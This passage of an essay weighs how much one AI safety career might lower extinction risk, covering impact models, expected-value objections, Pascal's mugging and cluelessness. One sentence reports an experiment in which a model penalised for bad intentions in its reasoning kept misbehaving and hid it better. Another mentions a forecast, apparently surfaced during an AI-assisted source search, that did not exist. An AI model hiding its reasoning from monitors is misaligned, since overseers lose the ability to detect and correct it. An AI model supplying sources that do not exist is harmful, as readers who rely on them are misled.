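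80,000 Hours also suspects an undercount for this reason, so it now estimates a few thousand people, not all of whom work on loss of control. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staffing at the AI companies and suggested that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred. This leaves out people at universities, charities and governments.

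The table shows how many microdooms one more worker averts at three workforce sizes, taking "a few thousand" to be 3,000. The last column replaces the 20 percentage points with 0.38, the superforecasters' estimate of the entire risk of extinction.

| People already working | Ideal workforce cuts risk by 20 points | Ideal workforce cuts risk by 0.38 points |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49.6 | 0.94 |
| 1,100 | 15.8 | 0.30 |
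| 3,000 | 5.8 | 0.11 |

The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. This doesn't hold for anyone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, even if 100,000 people could eliminate the risk. The writer warns at the start that the models assume a risk above 20%, so the minimum applies only to people who are already very worried. A sceptic might put the risk of existential catastrophe somewhat above 0.38%, since the superforecasters' estimate leaves out outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

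An effect of 0.11 microdooms would still save about 900 lives on average, far more than most people save in a career. But if the ideal workforce could remove only a hundredth of the risk, the average would be about nine lives.

### Why most workers fall below the average

A second model in the same post allows for some people achieving much more than others. It assumes that the 350 existing workers lower the risk by 10 percentage points in total and that a tenth of them account for 90% of this. The top 35 people therefore account for nine points, or about 2,600 microdooms each, and the other 315 for one point, or about 32 each.

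The mean for all 350 is 286 microdooms, but the post puts the median worker at 31 and the worker at the 90th percentile at 269. At least nine in ten people in this model are below the mean, because a few exceptional people pull it up.

These figures describe the average effect of people already in the field, so they can't be compared directly with the logarithmic model's estimate of 50 microdooms for the next recruit. In the logarithmic model, too, the first 350 workers lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points. The average worker has therefore averted nearly 300 microdooms in both models, about six times as many as the next recruit would avert in the logarithmic one.

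If recruits vary as much as existing workers do, the typical recruit adds about a ninth of the 50 microdooms, or between five and six. With 3,000 people already working, the typical recruit adds about 0.6. That is below the post's minimum even if the ideal workforce could cut the risk by 20 points. (A third model in the post spreads a 10-point reduction evenly over growth from 350 people to 10,000. It gives every recruit about 10 microdooms, whether they arrive early or late.)

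Taylor argued that newcomers should still expect the mean effect, not the typical one, because they don't know where in the distribution they will fall. That would be right for someone who knew nothing about their own prospects, but a commenter replied that people can make reasonable guesses, since someone who has published research and can get into a top doctoral programme has much better prospects than someone without either advantage. Taylor accepted that reviewing one's own suitability could change the answer.

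The content writer had good reason to expect to be well below the mean as a technical researcher, but that reason is much weaker evidence about how she might do as a writer. In this model, most of the expected value comes from a small chance of being exceptional, which adds to the case for a short test.

### A student's calculator

Hazem wanted a minimum that his sceptical college friends would accept, so he tried to choose cautious inputs. He expressed the result as the donation that would save the same number of lives through the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective ones. His main inputs were:

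- **Risk:** a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe.
- **Effect of research:** each doubling of all the safety research ever done lowers the risk by 5% of its current level.
- **Own contribution:** 1.7 researcher-years out of a total of about 15,000.
- **Replaceability:** 30% of his work would not have happened without him.
- **People at stake:** 90 billion.
- **Cost of saving a life by donating:** $4,000.

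The 1.7 researcher-years come from a very short career. Hazem would graduate in May 2029, and he assumed that AGI would arrive in about 2033 and make further work pointless, which left 3.6 years. He discounted those years for inexperience. A 1989 study of Norwegian universities found that the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, so their average output was 30% of the overall average. He counted his first two years at that rate and the rest at 70%.

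Most of the 90 billion people have not been born yet. If 3.3 billion people are born in each generation, and each generation has a 2% chance of being the last for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected number of future people is about 165 billion. Hazem halved this because a catastrophe might not be permanent, and adding the 8 billion people alive today gives roughly 90 billion.

His spreadsheet calculates $13.6 million for the whole career from these inputs, but multiplying the numbers in the post gives only about half that. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. If each doubling cuts the risk by 5%, this lowers the risk by about eight parts in a million. Multiplying by the 0.75% risk and the 30% share gives about 0.018 microdooms. With 90 billion people at stake, that is about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million.

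The post doesn't explain the difference. Hazem also reports that lowering the 5% to 3% cuts the result to $1 million a year, when it should fall by only two-fifths. The spreadsheet probably contains a step that the post leaves out.

Hazem discounts the donations because AGI, if it arrives soon and goes well, may end the poverty that the charities treat, in which case many of the people they save would have lived anyway. He values a donated dollar at about 74 cents, so matching $13.6 million takes $18.4 million. Spread over 3.6 years, that is his headline figure of $5.1 million a year.

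For people who care mainly about those now alive, 8 billion people are at stake instead of 90 billion, and the estimate from the post's inputs falls to about 150 lives and a donation of about $220,000 a year. Doubling the donation to match the spreadsheet makes it about $440,000. Few people could give that much, but a successful founder could, and starting a company was Hazem's other plan.

His intuition had also been far from what his own assumptions implied. With the inputs in the post, a risk of one in 13 would become about one in 13.00003.

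Hazem had cited the forecasting group Samotsvety for his 0.75% figure, but in May 2026 a member told him the group's estimate was 25%. His date for AGI was also wrong, and the January 2026 forecast he had cited for it did not exist. Hazem no longer knew where the 0.75% had come from and thought he had probably failed to check it while using an AI model to find sources. He added a warning that other numbers were likely to be wrong, and said he now endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

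The Samotsvety member thought the other inputs looked about right and that the correction strengthened the case for AI safety work. Using a 25% risk and leaving everything else unchanged raises the $13.6 million figure to more than $450 million, without any new information about what a graduate can do.

### How far apart the estimates are

Taylor's 2022 table covers several sets of opinions, from sceptical to very worried, and is more optimistic than Hazem's calculator because it counts many more future people. Taylor concluded that AI safety work looks unimportant only to someone who is confident that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work will almost certainly fail, and that humanity will soon die out anyway. One reader replied that many other careers would look just as valuable if they also got credit for the whole future. Taylor agreed and said the comparison had been with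 an ordinary academic career.

A LessWrong post from April 2026 estimates how much work on AI risk it takes to save a life. The low case assumes that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, which comes to a year of work per life saved. The middle case assumes that 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by five points, which comes to five minutes. The calculator could not produce a result for the high case, in which people live until the heat death of the universe.

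That estimate doesn't include the chance of a catastrophe, so its results make sense only if the "1%" and "5%" are percentage points off the total risk. If the 5% instead means a twentieth of a 10% risk, the middle result is ten times too high. The estimate also divides the field's total effect equally among its members, so it gives the average effect per person, not the effect of one more person joining.

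Converting the estimates to microdooms makes them easier to compare. The last column counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Estimate | Microdooms averted by one career | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal workers, mean | 286 | 2.3 million |
| Logarithmic model, 350 workers | 50 | 400,000 |
| Unequal workers, median | 31 | 250,000 |
| LessWrong, middle case | 10 | 80,000 |
| Logarithmic model, 3,000 workers, superforecasters' risk | 0.11 | 900 |
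| Hazem, from the inputs in the post | 0.018 | 150 |
| LessWrong, low case | 0.01 | 80 |

The highest figure is almost 30,000 times the lowest. Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about the size of the risk, not from disagreement about how research works. In the logarithmic model with an ideal workforce of 100,000, each doubling of the field removes about 6% of the risk that the ideal workforce could remove, which is close to Hazem's 5%. His estimate of one person's effect is so much lower mainly because he starts with a smaller risk, compares a short career with all the research that others will have done, and allows for the chance that someone else would have done the same work.

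Even on the highest estimate, one person has little control over the outcome. A career that averts 286 microdooms has about a one-in-3,500 chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival, and one that averts 50 has a one-in-20,000 chance. Someone who feels guilty because humanity's survival may depend on them can take some comfort that, on every estimate in the table, the outcome would almost certainly be the same without them.

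### Which inputs have evidence behind them

A few of the inputs are based on data. The size of the workforce is probably known to within a factor of about three. GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life through its top charities at $3,000 to $5,500, and the United Nations counts births. The productivity figures also come from data, but on Norwegian academics in the 1980s rather than people in AI safety.

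Estimates of replaceability are mostly guesswork. Hazem called his 30% a judgement and doubted that anyone could measure it. His only evidence was that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. He took this to mean that the field is short of talent. But it could also mean that each applicant is easier to replace, since more competition for each job makes it more likely that somebody equally good would have taken it. To find out which is right, someone would have to track the people who narrowly missed a place and the organisations that turned them down.

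Estimates of the size of the risk are opinions, as the surveys show, but many people have given one. Estimates of how much research reduces the risk have much less support. Hazem took his figure of 5% per doubling from the commenter who corrected Taylor. That commenter had suggested 5% to 10% without giving data, and Hazem admitted that nobody had measured the effect and that he was making the number up. Depending on that number, he wrote, the whole field might lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3. The lower figure is half the reduction he had imagined one person might achieve when he spoke of one in 13.1.

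No one can directly measure how much one person changes the odds, because there is only one world and a catastrophe either happens in it or doesn't. Researchers can test whether a method makes today's models behave better, which is useful evidence but doesn't show how the method will affect a much more capable system. 80,000 Hours is optimistic about several methods but warns that some of them may fail once humans can no longer judge a model's answers. It also describes an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning, after which the model kept misbehaving and got better at hiding it.

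An older online calculator tried to simplify the problem by having users enter three numbers: the total risk from AI, the share of it that doubling the safety community would remove, and the community's eventual size. One user replied that they were now confused about two numbers instead of one. Splitting a hard question into parts helps when people know something about the parts, but here the difficulty moves to estimating how much risk doubling the community would remove.

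The models leave out some influences. *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, another online calculator, treats progress in AI and progress in AI safety as independent. Its maker calls this approximation "vastly inaccurate" because advanced AI could speed up safety research. If AI comes to do most of that research, one more human might matter much less, or might matter more by directing thousands of AI systems. The models in the table also leave out the possibility that the work raises the risk. Several of Hazem's readers thought this was his biggest omission or the main difficulty.

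### Karnofsky's objection

In *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell argued that people should not act on calculations like these as they stand. He was writing about choosing charities, but the reasoning applies equally to careers. Actions that do an extraordinary amount of good are rare, so when a rough calculation implies that someone has found one, an error in the calculation is often the more likely explanation.

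Karnofsky's remedy is to combine the calculation with a prior, which is what a person would have expected before doing it. The less reliable the calculation, the closer the final answer should stay to the prior. Suppose the median career someone might choose to do good saves 10 lives, and about two-thirds of such careers save between one and 100. Someone then calculates that a particular career would save 3,400 lives, the number implied by Hazem's $13.6 million.

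If such calculations are usually right to within a factor of two, the best guess falls only to about 2,100 lives. If they are often off by a factor of 100 in either direction, it falls to about 32. On a scale where each step multiplies the number of lives by 10, the prior is at 1 and the calculated figure is at about 3.5. The less reliable calculation gets only a fifth of the weight, so the best guess moves a fifth of the way from 1 to 3.5, which puts it at about 1.5, or 32 lives.

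This applies even to someone who has chosen every input carefully. Hazem said he had made each assumption as modest as possible, but Karnofsky thought that most attempts to be conservative don't lower the result nearly enough. Cautious guesses also don't correct for an input that was left out. And people tend to compare several careers and pick the one with the highest estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too high.

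Some value remains after the adjustment. In the example, 32 lives is the middle of the remaining range, but a small chance of a much larger effect raises the average to about 270. Someone who goes by expected value would use the average, which would be higher if careers that save enormous numbers of people were less rare than the example assumes. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, argues that work on existential risk is still worthwhile despite the objection. The answer depends mainly on how rare extremely valuable actions are, and a person's own experience of ordinary jobs and charities is a poor guide to that.

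Karnofsky's practical advice is easier to accept than any particular prior. *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates* summarises it as saying that a good way of deciding must prefer well-grounded estimates to shaky ones. Hazem's comparison treats them equally. He multiplies a largely guessed number of lives by the cost of saving a life through charities whose results have been studied, and the answer in dollars looks as reliable as the price of a malaria net.

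GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* discusses a related approach called cluster thinking, which means weighing several separate arguments without letting any one of them decide the matter. If two plans have the same estimated chance of success, a person should hesitate more over the one whose reasoning is less certain. A worried person might also consider whether people in the field say they need help, whether anybody has used the work of similar newcomers, and their own performance in a short test.

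Hazem told a reader that he would act on a comparison between careers only if one came out much better than the other, perhaps by a factor of five. A calculator's comparison of two jobs in AI safety can sometimes meet that standard. The size of the risk and the effect of each doubling of research are the same for both jobs, so they cancel out, and the person only has to judge where they would be more productive and harder to replace. A nurse wondering whether to leave nursing for AI safety would have to estimate the risk and the effect of research as well, because they don't cancel out in that comparison.

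## When the chance of helping is tiny and the effect may be harmful

The nurse might accept an estimate of how much one career lowers the risk and still have two doubts about leaving nursing. A chance of one in 20,000 may seem too small to act on, and the work might raise the risk instead.

### Voters and nuclear engineers

Philosophers have argued about small chances mostly by discussing elections. One vote almost never decides a national election, so some writers concluded that nobody can justify voting by its effect on the result. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counted this reasoning among five common mistakes in "moral mathematics".

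He used an estimate that a voter in a large, closely fought American state had a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a presidential election, at a time when there were about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate would leave the average American better off by *b*, the expected benefit of a vote is 200 million × *b* / 100 million, or 2*b*. Voting is therefore worthwhile if 2*b* is greater than the burden it places on the voter and everyone else. If *b* is $50, an hour at the polling station has an expected benefit of $100, nearly all of it for other people. Similarly, a one-in-a-million chance of helping a million people is worth as much, on average, as certainly helping one of them.

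Parfit accepted that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But he thought a nuclear engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million people. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored chances that small would ignore every component. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, there would be a million such chances in ten days, and the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

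Small chances therefore matter when an act could affect very many people, or when people take the same chance very many times. Work on AI safety meets both conditions, because a catastrophe would affect everyone and thousands of people each have a small chance of preventing it. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, pointed out that any benevolent person could accept the argument, not only utilitarians.

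The chance of deciding an election is open to dispute. Barnett quotes an opponent, Jason Brennan, who thinks the expected benefit of a typical vote for a good candidate is "far less than a millionth of a penny". Such estimates depend heavily on how confidently someone can predict the result. Suppose a million people vote. If each independently has a 51% chance of choosing the favourite, a tie is too unlikely to be worth considering. But if the favourite's share could equally well be anything from 45% to 55%, the chance of a tie is about one in 100,000.

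People who are certain that AI will destroy humanity, or certain that it won't, should think that one more researcher hardly matters, just as voters who expect a landslide should think that one more vote hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is has more reason to think the outcome could be close, so the uncertainty that distresses them also makes their help more likely to matter.

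### Thresholds and slack

Often nothing changes until enough people act. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) built on Parfit's work to deal with such cases. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains his argument using the example of buying meat. Suppose a shop orders another 100 chickens each time it has sold 100. Ninety-nine purchases out of 100 make no difference, and the other one leads to 100 more deaths. A shopper who doesn't know how many the shop has sold has a 1% chance of causing 100 deaths. That averages one death per chicken bought, just as if there were no threshold.

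The argument also applies to campaigns. Suppose a minister will change a policy after receiving 10,000 letters, and a volunteer thinks the final number could be anything up to 20,000. The volunteer's letter has about a one-in-20,000 chance of making the difference.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that real systems contain slack. Shops and wholesalers throw food away, so a small fall in sales may slightly increase waste without affecting the farm. The shopper's chance of causing 100 deaths may then be much lower than 1%. Similarly, a volunteer who knows that only 1,000 to 2,000 people will write to the minister has no chance of sending the ten-thousandth letter.

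AI safety may have slack too. If a company's safety team can't keep up with the research it already has, it may never use another paper. But slack can't make every contribution worthless if many contributions together have an effect. If selling 100,000 fewer chickens would lead farms to raise fewer, and purchases are largely alike, the average effect of a purchase can't be close to zero. Someone with no special information should use the average to estimate their own effect. Someone who knows that a minister is far from acting, or that nobody reads a certain kind of report, should use a lower estimate or do something else.

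Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help without making the difference. In another of Parfit's examples, 1,000 people each pour a pint of water into a cart that supplies 1,000 thirsty men in a desert. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, yet together the pints relieve intense thirst. On Nefsky's account, pouring in a pint helps as long as the men might still go thirsty partly because too few people contribute. A letter to the minister can likewise help even if the campaign ends up with 3,000 more letters than it needed.

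Nefsky's condition fits a lot of work on AI safety better than the idea of one person tipping the balance does, since researchers build on one another's results and campaigners need others to join them. It may also comfort someone who fears being superfluous. But it shows only that a person has a reason to take part, not how strong that reason is, so the nurse couldn't use it to decide whether AI safety matters more than the patients they would leave.

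### Pascal's mugging

Parfit thought that when the stakes are very high, people should not ignore even a tiny chance. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) shows how a thief could exploit this view. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return many times its value the next day. Pascal refuses because the mugger is less likely to pay the more he promises.

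The mugger then says he has magical powers and can provide any finite amount of happiness. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

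Yudkowsky invented and named the problem in a blog post, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*. In his version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

Pascal sensibly became more doubtful as the mugger's earlier promises grew, but his mistake may have been to then give the same probability to every later promise. Karnofsky's way of adjusting rough estimates would have helped him, because it treats an enormous claimed benefit as a reason for suspicion. It doesn't completely solve the problem, since the mugger can always increase the offer, and Pascal is safe only if his doubts grow at least as fast.

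In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. A brewery that also develops vaccines could stop it, but it needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy the stranger a pint. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if so, a one-in-a-million chance that the pint would stop it, which gives the pint a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction. If humanity could last another billion years, 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint would save ten lives on average.

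This is uncomfortably similar to some arguments for working on existential risk, and the number of future people comes from real papers on the subject. Few people would feel obliged to buy the pint, but it is harder to find a rule that lets them refuse without also implying that Parfit's engineer should ignore the reactor.

### Recklessness and timidity

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why every such rule has a drawback. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Next he offers 100 years, with the probability multiplied by 0.999 again. Each swap seems worth making, because it multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years,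 but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and its owner dies that night.

There are only three ways out:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit and any chance, however tiny, some finite reward is large enough to make the gamble better. A reckless person accepts all the devil's swaps.
- **Timidity:** at some point no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for even a slight fall in its probability. A timid person refuses one of the swaps.
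- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Each swap may then be an improvement although the last ticket is worse than the first.

Timidity has strange results, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can change it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This is plainly an improvement. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and it saves nobody in that 1% of cases. A timid person who thinks no number of lives could justify lowering the chance from 10% to 9.9% must reject at least one of these improvements.

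Timidity can also make people's choices depend on things they can't affect. If there is a limit to how good the world can be, and distant galaxies were once full of happy people, the world may already be close to that limit. Ending extreme poverty on Earth would then hardly matter.

Recklessness also has problems. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit. Another problem is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with a probability of one half, 4 with a probability of one quarter, 8 with one eighth, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore trade any prize they won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both views and don't choose between them.

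Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, and spending it on research that might one day allow infinitely many blissful lives. He thinks the research can be better even if its chance of success is only one in 10¹⁰⁰. His own intuition is against this, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

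That is a good reason to doubt the intuition, but it doesn't show that the opposite view is right. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values become huge, and that people can put it aside without being irrational. Christian Tarsney describes a middle position called permissivism, in which a person has incomplete preferences and neither accepts nor rejects every such gamble. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he recommends permissivism to people who dislike fanaticism, because a general rule against fanaticism conflicts with extremely plausible principles.

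### Whether AI safety is a mugging

A worried person can see where a career in AI safety falls among the philosophers' examples without solving the paradox. This table shows the range of published estimates for such a career alongside those examples.

| Act | Chance that it succeeds | What success brings |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety career, highest estimate | 1 in 3,500 | Prevents a catastrophe for 8 billion people |
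| AI safety career, lowest estimate | 1 in 100 million | The same |
| Parfit's vote | 1 in 100 million | A better president for 200 million people |
| Balfour's pint | 1 in a quadrillion | 10 quadrillion future lives |
| Bostrom's wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1,000 quadrillion happy days |
| Beckstead and Thomas's last ticket | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of happy life |

Even the lowest estimate for a career equals the chance Parfit gave his voter and is ten million times the chance that the pint saves humanity. Someone who would vote to affect the result can't consistently dismiss AI safety just because the chance of helping is small, though a career takes far more time and effort than a vote. The EA Forum's page makes a similar comparison with voting to defend causes that have been called muggings.

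A group's chance of helping can also be much larger than each member's. In the logarithmic model of the field, 350 people together lowered the risk by about ten percentage points, which is a one-in-ten chance of preventing a catastrophe. If people ignored any chance below one in 1,000, all 350 would have stayed out of the field. The mugger's case is different, because a thousand people handing over their wallets would almost certainly achieve nothing.

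AI safety is more like the mugging in the quality of its evidence. Political scientists can estimate the chance of a tie from past elections, but there is no past case of researchers preventing an AI catastrophe. If the field's work turns out to be useless, nobody in it has any chance of preventing one. This uncertainty is a reason to question the estimate of one person's chance of helping, and it would be just as good a reason if that estimate were one in ten.

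The comparison with a mugging is much fairer when someone defends an action with a tiny chance of working by pointing to an enormous number of future people. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that such calculations often greatly exaggerate the benefits.

Thorstad first objects to confusing one century's risk with the total risk over all future centuries. The 10 quadrillion people in Balfour's story will live only if humanity survives for a billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires an average extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Preventing one plague doesn't bring the average risk anywhere near that low.

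He also thinks people overlook the risks that remain. If humanity gets through this century but faces a 20% risk of extinction in every later one, it will survive about four more centuries on average. With a 1% risk, it will survive about 99. Someone who thinks the world will always be very dangerous should therefore value preventing any single catastrophe less, though most people expect the opposite. Balfour's Pascal argues more crudely that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway, which cuts the value of the pint from ten lives to a tenth of a life.

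Thorstad's remaining objection is that estimates of the future population often assume humanity will fill whatever space is available, though birth rates could fall well below the level this would require.

Some people reply that most of the danger comes in the period when superintelligence first appears, and that humanity will be much safer afterwards. If they are right, Thorstad's corrections matter less. His criticisms hardly affect the case based on the 8 billion people alive today, because that case doesn't depend on humanity surviving for a billion years.

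### Wanting to have made the difference

People can want the world to go well and also want to be the ones who made it go better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that these wishes can conflict. In one of their examples, a woman jumps in to rescue a drowning child before a better-placed passer-by can, because she wants to be the rescuer. In another, a man hopes that a landslide is severe because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one.

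Similarly, a person who has spent ten years on AI safety may be disappointed to have achieved nothing if the danger turns out never to have existed, even though that is the best news they could have had.

The conflict affects people's choices when they don't know what their work will achieve. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing 0.2 of a life. The risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, one will save four people and the other nobody. The table shows the total benefit in lives.

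| | Rio chooses safe | Rio chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Renzo chooses safe** | 3.6 | 1.8 or 5.8 |
| **Renzo chooses risky** | 1.8 or 5.8 | 4 |

Looking only at his own work, each man can choose a safe project that saves 1.8 lives for certain or a risky one that saves two on average but has a 50% chance of saving nobody. If he badly wants to be sure he helped, he will choose the safe project. If both men do this, they save 3.6 lives in total. If both chose the risky project, they would save four for certain, but one of them would save nobody.

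Suppose there are ten plausible ways to make superintelligence safe, and only one will work. If researchers divide evenly among all ten, nine-tenths of them will spend their careers on something that fails, even though the field succeeds. If they all insist on projects with visible results, nobody may try the one that works. In reality, all ten could fail. But a researcher whose approach fails may still have been part of a group that was right to try them all.

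Wanting reliable odds can cause the same problem. Greaves and colleagues imagine one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball from each. Two people each choose an urn, and one wins if the ball from her urn is black, the other if hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and, say, 11 with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one will win, so they are certain to save 11 people, but if both prefer the known odds, they save only ten.

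Some donors give to malaria charities rather than to work on preventing extinction for a similar reason, because experiments have shown roughly what malaria nets achieve. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor with $1,000 and perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction. If she chooses the malaria charity out of caution, she is being cautious about whether her own money does any good. Caution about what happens to the world could lead her to fund extinction work instead, since extinction is among the worst things that could happen. Wilkinson, as well as Beckstead and Thomas, would ask how she could justify acting on so tiny a chance, but that is a separate question from whether she should care who makes the difference.

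Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. They accept that someone might want it because it would give their life meaning, and that a sacrifice with no effect can feel pointless. But they doubt that a person who seeks meaning through helping others can find more of it by choosing work that helps others less.

This is a good argument about which project to choose, though it may not change how anyone feels. Rio and Renzo can avoid the worse result if each cares about what they achieve together, and someone in AI safety could try to care about what the field achieves in the same way. Even then, they may never know whether the field mattered. If there is no catastrophe, the danger may have been small, or other people may have prevented it. Anyone who needs to know that they personally made the difference will probably never find out, even if their career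 is successful.

### Work that raises the risk

All these arguments assume that the work either helps or has no effect. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action lowers the risk or raises it. One of Hazem's readers thought the whole difficulty of working on AI was making sure one's effect was positive. The reader argued that even useless research does harm by distracting people, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

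Another reader argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The usual example is Christiano's method of training AI on people's ratings. Its purpose was to make systems do what people want. OpenAI used it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, a helpful assistant that millions of people wanted. ChatGPT's success brought more money and competition into the industry, leaving less time to solve the problems that had worried Christiano.

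Christiano replied to this criticism in 2023, arguing that simpler methods would have worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that companies would soon have adopted the method anyway. He also thought researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could study the harder cases in which it fails.

His reply is plausible, but it weakens the case that his work helped. If others would soon have developed the method, his work did little to speed up AI and gave safety researchers only a short head start. Neither side can know how the past ten years would have gone without the method. ChatGPT's success also made far more people take the danger seriously, including the content writer, though it is hard to say how much that helped.

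The chance that work will do harm reduces its expected value. Suppose some work has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by *x* and a 10% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.9*x* − 0.1*x*, or 0.8*x*. Hazem suggested odds like these when his readers raised the possibility of harm. The table applies several sets of odds to a career that would avert 50 microdooms if it helped.

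| Chance that the work helps | Chance that it harms | Expected reduction | For a 50-microdoom career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8*x* | 40 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.4*x* | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.2*x* | −10 |

A modest doubt about whether the work helps or harms matters much less than the disagreement over how large its effect is, where estimates differ by factors of thousands. Serious doubt can remove the whole expected benefit. If harm is as likely as help and would be equally large, the expected benefit is zero, however large the possible effect.

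The harm could also be larger than the benefit. If the work would raise the risk twice as much when it goes wrong as it would lower it when it helps, it needs more than a two-thirds chance of helping to be worth doing. Some people also think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who gives harm they cause nine times as much weight as equal help would see no net benefit in work with a 90% chance of helping and a 10% chance of doing equal harm.

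### Not knowing the odds

These calculations require a probability, and a person may have no good way to choose one. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness when it is so severe that people can't tell whether an action makes the world better or worse overall.

After getting the pint, Balfour's stranger torments Pascal by warning that driving to one grocery shop would take him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put some future politician in a reckless mood, so he suggests treating the two dangers as equal and choosing the more convenient shop. The stranger replies that being able to tell a frightening story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally likely.

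In 2016, Hilary Greaves distinguished a kind of uncertainty she called simple cluelessness. Everyday choices have vast, unforeseeable effects, for example by changing who meets whom and which children are later born. Usually we have no evidence that these effects favour one choice over the other, so it is reasonable to treat them as cancelling out. This describes Pascal's shopping fairly well.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons for and against an action and no good way to weigh them. Safety research may produce methods that prevent a catastrophe, but it may also make AI more profitable and bring the danger closer. No one can assume that these effects balance, because they are too different and the reasons for expecting them are too specific.

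Suppose the nurse thinks the chance that safety work helps is between 40% and 90%, and can't narrow it further. The expected effect then ranges from raising the risk by 0.2*x* to lowering it by 0.8*x*. Andreas Mogensen has examined a rule for such cases that allows any option unless another is better on every probability in the range. Judged only by its effect on the risk, taking the job is better than declining it at 90% and worse at 40%, so the rule allows the nurse to do either.

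Mogensen showed that if the long-run effects of a donation are uncertain enough, the rule can't even rank a malaria charity above one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Many readers will take this as a sign that the rule is flawed or that the ranges are too wide. Mogensen concluded that no convincing theory yet both takes this uncertainty seriously and supports the usual priorities of effective altruists.

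More recent work, including Anthony DiGiovanni's, adds the problem of unawareness. People can't give a probability to an outcome they have never thought of, and many of the most important effects of work on AI may be like this. A researcher in 2017 could have worried about speeding up AI in general without imagining the particular events that followed ChatGPT. Widening the range doesn't fully solve this, because nobody knows how much they have left out.

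Cluelessness about long-run effects is not a special reason to avoid AI safety. Greaves and colleagues point out that malaria charities also have enormously uncertain effects on the distant future. Staying in nursing must have some uncertain long-run effects too. If a person can't tell which choice is best in the very long run, they may reasonably decide by the effects they can foresee. For the nurse these include effects on patients, and for someone who expects superintelligence within ten years they also include its danger to people now alive. The evidence about effects over the next ten years is poor, but better than the evidence about effects over the next billion years.

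### Finding out whether the work helps

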